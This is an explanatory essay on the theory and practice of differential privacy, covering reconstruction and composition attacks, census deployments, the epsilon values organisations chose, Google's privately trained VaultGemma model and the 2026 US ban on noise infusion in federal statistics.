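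These rules let a curator build complicated analyses from simple ones. To publish the average age of 1,000 people, the curator can release a noisy total and a noisy count, each with ε = 0.1, and divide one by the other. The total has a sensitivity of 100, so its noise has a scale of 1,000, which shifts the average by about a year. The noise in the count has a smaller effect. Dividing the two results doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, so the whole analysis has ε = 0.2. Dwork and colleagues note that the general rules for combining and processing releases were known in 2006 but did not appear in the original paper.

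All of this holds whatever an attacker knows or later learns, and however much computing power they have, because the definition doesn't mention an attacker.

### Answering questions or publishing once

A privacy budget suits a curator who answers questions as they arrive, but statistical agencies mostly publish a fixed set of tables. The statisticians whom Dwork and colleagues consulted strongly preferred noisy tables. In the 2006 paper, Dwork and her co-authors proved a limit on what one such release can do.

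The proof uses queries on a database whose records each consist of d bits. For each row, a query specifies some of the bits and checks whether an odd number of them are 1. It may specify different bits in different rows, and its answer is the number of rows that pass. A curator who sees the query before releasing anything can answer it easily, since its sensitivity is 1. But unless the database has at least about 2^(d/4)/√ε rows, a single release made before the queries are known looks almost the same, for at least two-thirds of them, whether no rows pass or all of them do. At ε = 1, ignoring constants, that threshold is about 34 million rows for 100-bit records and 10^15 for 200-bit records.

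A random choice of bits divides the possible records into two halves, those that would pass and those that would not. Differential privacy lets any one record change the probability of an output by only a small factor. Each half contains an enormous number of possible records, so these small changes almost cancel when averaged over either half, and the release reveals almost nothing about which half a person's record came from.

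This result depends on the strict ratio. Publishing 100 random records would answer most of these queries to within about a tenth of n, but would expose 100 people. Dwork and colleagues defended the ratio partly by saying that it "is achievable at very little cost". That is fair for answering questions one at a time, but their own theorem shows that the ratio can greatly reduce the accuracy of a one-off release.

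Despite this limit, a single release can accurately answer a very large class of ordinary counting queries, which apply the same rule to every record, such as "what fraction are smokers over 60?" Blum, Ligett and Roth proved this in *A Learning Theory Approach to Non-Interactive Database Privacy* (2008). The release is a synthetic database, made up of artificial records.

Their method relies on the fact that a fairly small random sample gives nearly the right answer to every query in the class at once. For k queries and an error of α, about (log k)/α² records are enough, however large the original database is. The curator can't publish such a sample, because it contains real records, so the curator scores every possible database of that size by its worst error on the k queries. The curator then picks one at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the error grows. This is the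 exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Kunal Talwar had introduced in 2007. If the original database has n records, one person's record changes each score by at most 1/n, so the choice is differentially private. When n is large enough, the curator is likely to pick an accurate database, even though far more of the candidates are inaccurate.

Going from a thousand queries to a million multiplies the noise by a thousand if each query is answered separately with the Laplace mechanism. With this method the error at most doubles, because the logarithm of the number of queries only doubles.

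The two results are compatible because they involve different numbers of queries. The method of Blum, Ligett and Roth needs n to be larger than the logarithm of the number of queries, among other factors. If a query can use different bits in each of n rows, there are about 2^(nd) possible queries. The base-2 logarithm of that number is nd, which is at least n, so the method's guarantee doesn't apply. If a query must use the same bits in every row, there are only about 2^d queries, with a logarithm of d, and a database of moderate size is enough. This requires a trusted curator. Dwork and colleagues proved that if people scramble their own records, as in Warner's technique, even these simpler queries need a number of people that grows exponentially with d.

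The method also has two practical limits. The first is that the values in each record must come from a finite list. If incomes can be any real number, no differentially private release can guarantee accurate answers even to "what fraction earn between a and b?" Rounding to the nearest dollar avoids this. The second limit, computation, is more serious. With 20-bit records and a sample of 1,000, the curator would have to score about 2^20,000 candidates. Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan showed in 2011 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can always produce a synthetic database that is accurate even for questions about pairs of attributes. The difficulty comes from requiring the answers to take the form of a synthetic database. With d attributes there are at most d² such questions, as Blum, Ligett and Roth point out, and a curator can efficiently publish noisy answers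 to all of them.

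## What attacks, deployments and prizes have shown since 2006

In 2006, k-anonymity was a rival to differential privacy and was much easier to explain. Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney had proposed it in 1998. The curator publishes individual records but makes details such as age and postcode less precise, until every record matches at least k − 1 others on those details. Someone who knows Alice's age and address then can't narrow her down to a group of fewer than k people.

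In 2008, Srivatsava Ganta, Shiva Kasiviswanathan and Adam Smith showed in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* that k-anonymity can fail when two curators publish data about some of the same people. Suppose Alice has been to two hospitals and each publishes records with k = 4. At one hospital, the four patients who could be Alice have asthma, diabetes, flu and hepatitis. At the other, they have diabetes, migraine, anaemia and gout. Only diabetes is on both lists, so Alice has diabetes. Both hospitals satisfied k-anonymity, and neither could have spotted the problem from its own data.

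Under differential privacy, which is a property of the procedure that produces a table, the two hospitals' privacy losses add up to a known total. k-anonymity has no such rule because it is a property of the table itself. This rule is probably the main reason differential privacy has lasted, since data curators rarely know what others will publish.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

Dinur and Nissim had proved that overly accurate answers to too many questions expose a database, but their proof didn't establish how well an attack would work on official statistics. The US Census Bureau tested this by attacking its own 2010 tables. Before making those tables, it had protected people mainly by swapping, which exchanges some households' records between areas. Each table for a census block gives counts of the people living there, such as how many are women or how many are aged 34, and these counts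 can be written as equations. The bureau's staff used software to search for lists of people that satisfied all the equations.

According to Angwin, the rebuilt records were right about location, sex, age and ethnicity for 46% of the population. The bureau then linked them with commercial databases and proposed names for about 138 million people. It checked these names against its confidential files and confirmed more than 52 million. An outsider couldn't have made that check, and would have been wrong more often than right.

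The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper raised a more basic objection in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), which was that the bureau had not checked how well guessing would do. They compared this to running a clinical trial without a control group. In a block with many residents, a randomly chosen age and sex will often match somebody. They simulated such guesses, assigned each made-up record the most common race and ethnicity in its block, and estimated that about 41% would match a real person, not much lower than the bureau's 46%.

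The bureau replied by looking at people for whom this kind of guess fails. In a later paper, John Abowd, its former chief scientist, and colleagues reported that in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker can verify from the published tables alone that the reconstruction is perfect. Those blocks contain 3.4 million people who are easy to single out and whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one in the block. The attack identified race and ethnicity correctly for 95% of them, whereas guessing the most common answer would be wrong for all of them.

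This is a good reply, and it fits the definition of differential privacy better than the original headline did. The definition doesn't count a guess about Alice based on her neighbours as a loss caused by her record, so the attack should be judged by how much it improves on guessing. It hardly improves on guessing for the population as a whole, but it does far better for people who stand out from their neighbours. Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the 46% figure proved little, but the experiment still showed that swapping left some people exposed. It didn't show that differential privacy was the only remedy.

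### A correct proof and faulty code

The proof for the Laplace mechanism assumes that the noise can be any real number. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and in 2012 Ilya Mironov, then at Microsoft Research, showed that this can break the privacy guarantee.

Suppose a program can only produce noise of 0, ±0.3, ±1.1 and a few larger values. If the true count is 130, it can publish 130.3. If the true count is 131, publishing 130.3 would require noise of −0.7, which isn't on the list. An attacker who sees 130.3 can therefore rule out 131, whatever ε the curator chose. In ordinary computer arithmetic, the gaps between possible noise values are far too small to affect accuracy, but an attacker can look for them in the last digits of the answer.

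Mironov found the flaw in all four general-purpose systems publicly available at the time. He fixed it by limiting the range of the output and rounding it to a coarser grid, which removes the telltale digits. The Census Bureau later avoided the problem by drawing whole-number noise with exact arithmetic. The 2006 proof was sound, but a curator who relies on it also depends on the software being written correctly.

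### What organisations chose for ε

The Census Bureau, an early target of attacks, was also an early user of differential privacy. In 2008 it applied a slightly weaker version of the definition to OnTheMap, a public tool that shows where workers live and work. Technology companies followed. Dwork told Angwin that differential privacy is in every device Apple sells, as well as in Google's Chrome browser and Microsoft's Windows.

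These companies mostly used variants of Warner's coin-flipping technique, in which each device scrambles its data before sending it. The scrambling adds error, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can tolerate it. Google's system for Chrome, which the company described in 2014, also stored the scrambled version of each answer and reused it, so that nobody could average away the noise over many reports.

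| Use | Documented ε | What the ε covers |
|---|---|---|
| OnTheMap, 2008 | Between 8 and 9 | A worker's record in the published map data |
| Apple's Mac software, 2016 | 1 or 2 per item, up to 16 a day | What one user's device sends |
| 2020 census, redistricting data | 17.14 for people, 2.47 for housing | The whole release |
| Google's VaultGemma, 2025 | 2 | One passage of training text |

Most of these values are far larger than those in the theoretical papers. Jun Tang and colleagues worked out Apple's figures in 2017 by examining its code, and pointed out that the privacy allowance was renewed every day, so the total privacy loss had no limit. Apple objected to adding up the losses for different kinds of data. Adding them does assume that someone can link all of a user's reports, but the definition is meant to cover that worst case.

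The 2020 census used an ε of 17.14, and exp(17.14) is about 28 million. An attacker who starts with even odds about some fact could in principle end up 99.999996% certain, so the formal guarantee for the release as a whole is almost meaningless. The actual protection is better, because the bureau divided ε among many tables and several levels of geography, and an attacker would have to exploit all of them perfectly. But the evidence for that comes from experiments rather than from the theorem. Abowd and colleagues ran their attack on data with the new protection and found that it no longer worked. They also tested alternatives, and reported that these either failed to protect people or damaged the data too much for redistricting. Desfontaines gives a similar account in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. The bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the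 data more useful than the other options that stopped the attack, and it set the parameters for usefulness rather than for a strong provable guarantee.

The noise made the published counts less accurate, but Dwork blamed most of the error on a later step. The bureau's program, TopDown, adds noise and then adjusts the results so that no count is negative. This adjustment is harmless to privacy, as all later processing is, but it introduces a bias. If an empty block gets Laplace noise with a scale of 10, half of the results are negative and become zero, while the other half average 10. A thousand empty blocks would gain about 5,000 imaginary residents. TopDown also makes the blocks add up to the totals for larger areas, so those 5,000 have to come out of blocks where people actually live. (The bureau used noise of a different shape, but the bias arises in the same way.)

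Dwork told Angwin that she wished the bureau would abandon this step or also release the noisy counts, which are right on average. *Noisy Data from the Noisy Census* (King, 2022) listed the file of noisy counts as still unreleased in April 2022. The bureau published it in 2023.

### A language model that forgets single passages

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, which may contain private information. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, with differential privacy from the start. At each training step, the software limits how much any one passage can change the model and then adds noise. Google prompted the finished model with the openings of passages from its training data and found no sign that it had memorised the rest.

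Differential privacy made VaultGemma considerably less capable. Google said it performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. It scored about 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with about 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. The ε of 2 also applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, rather than to each person, so the model can still learn a private fact if many passages mention it.

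### Prizes

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity* won the Test-of-Time Award of the Theory of Cryptography Conference in 2016 and the Gödel Prize, for theoretical computer science, in 2017. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith shared the 2021 Kanellakis Award, which honours theory with a practical effect, with Blum and Dinur. That list reflects the early history more fairly than most accounts do. Dwork alone received the US National Medal of Science in 2025 and the Japan Prize in 2026, which also recognised her work on the fairness of algorithms. The prizes are good evidence of what experts think of the idea, but the judges did not test whether it protects people's privacy.

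### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the US Secretary of Commerce banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from protecting statistics by adding random values to data, which the government calls noise infusion. The order, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), lists accurate and objective information as a primary goal. It makes coarsening (rounding figures, grouping them or giving ranges) the preferred method and allows suppression (withholding figures) only as a last resort. The law that requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential still applies.

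The complaint about accuracy has some merit. Counts for small places did become less accurate in 2020, and the error became much easier to see. Census figures had always contained errors, including those from swapping, but they looked exact. In *Differential Perspectives*, boyd and Sarathy argue that the change weakened trust in both the data and the bureau by exposing long-standing limitations.

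The Center for Renewing America, a policy group founded by Russell Vought, the White House budget director, warned that even if the census asked about citizenship, "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" while the bureau used differential privacy. This is more or less accurate, but the law already requires it, since the Census Act makes it a crime to publish data from which a person's answers can be identified. If the group mainly wants good counts of noncitizens, noise is a problem only for small areas, because an error of a few dozen hardly matters in a large county.

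Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, replied on July 2 together with Abowd, Smith and four others. They argued that the order served political interests, bypassed legally required procedures and would bring less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. One of their examples is a fictional county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The bureau publishes only totals that cover two businesses. With some numbers added, the totals might be:

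| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both businesses in South Bend | 40 |
| Both breweries | 50 |
| Publicly owned companies (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler) | 30 |
| Both businesses in North Bend | 25 |

Adding 50 and 30 counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend business once. Subtracting South Bend's 40 leaves 40, so the North Bend brewery has 20 employees. The other three numbers follow immediately.

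Dwork and her co-signatories slightly overstate the case when they conclude that coarsening can't be fixed. The bureau could block this calculation by withholding one of the four totals, but it would have to find every such combination among billions of published figures, and users would lose each total it withheld. Coarse figures also aren't necessarily more accurate than noisy ones. Rounding a count to the nearest ten can change it by as much as five, while Laplace noise at ε = 1 changes it by less than three about 95% of the time.

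At a statistics conference in Boston in August, officials explained how they interpret the order. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that they count swapping as noise, so the bureau can't simply return to its 2010 methods. They also rule out synthetic data as the final protection for a published product, though not for other purposes, such as filling in missing answers. They still allow random rounding for some products other than the 2030 census. For example, a count of 131 might become 130 most of the time and 135 otherwise. This rounding is random but does not satisfy differential privacy, because if a true 130 always stays at 130, anyone who sees 135 knows that the count wasn't 130.

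Hart, who heads the nonprofit Data Foundation, also argued that the bureau's staff had long presented the choice of ε as technical when it was a decision about how much risk to accept. This is the best argument on the department's side. Elected governments and their appointees can reasonably decide how to trade privacy against accuracy. But the department could have done that by ordering a larger ε. Banning the method removes one way of making the trade, and the department's stated aim of accuracy doesn't explain why a ban was necessary.

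### Delays, and a test on published findings

The order soon affected what the government published. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had been ready to add noise to some of its statistics, but switched to grouping and rounding. It says this lets it publish more data while protecting companies, presumably compared with its earlier practice of withholding figures. On August 4 the Census Bureau said it had no release date for the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey of households, while it looked for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the delay on the order. The bureau later scheduled the one-year estimates for October 29.

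Census Bureau officials in Boston said that they were not discontinuing any products but conceded that the bureau would be unable to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). These statements are compatible because a series can continue with less detail. The losses will fall mostly on small places and small groups, for which exact figures pose the greatest privacy risk.

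In October, Alessandro Acquisti of MIT and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of how differential privacy affects social science. They examined 303 findings from 93 published studies. MIT Sloan's *New research finds privacy protections preserve most social science findings* (2026) reports that about 91% of the conclusions held under commonly used settings and 77% under much stronger privacy. The distortions were generally smaller than the variation seen in many replication studies.

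This is useful evidence against the claim that noise ruins research, though about 27 of the 303 conclusions changed at the usual settings. It is less informative about redistricting, where people need counts for individual blocks rather than general conclusions. Anyone judging the order would also want to know how many of the same findings survive coarsening.

The order remained in place in early December 2026. Courts have not settled whether the Census Bureau may use noise. In February, before the order, a federal panel dismissed a suit over the 2020 methods because the plaintiffs filed too late, as Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) reports. On December 4 the bureau said it was working towards publishing the survey's five-year estimates in January 2027. These cover smaller places than the one-year estimates.

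The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that the survey will move gradually to compliant methods by 2029. Some employment statistics will keep their noise for now, because agreements with the states that supply the data require it. For the 2030 census, the bureau plans to release trial data in mid-2027 and ask for comments. Abowd expects a drastic loss of detail. He told NPR he was "pretty sure" that most political mapmakers would find the new redistricting data unusable.
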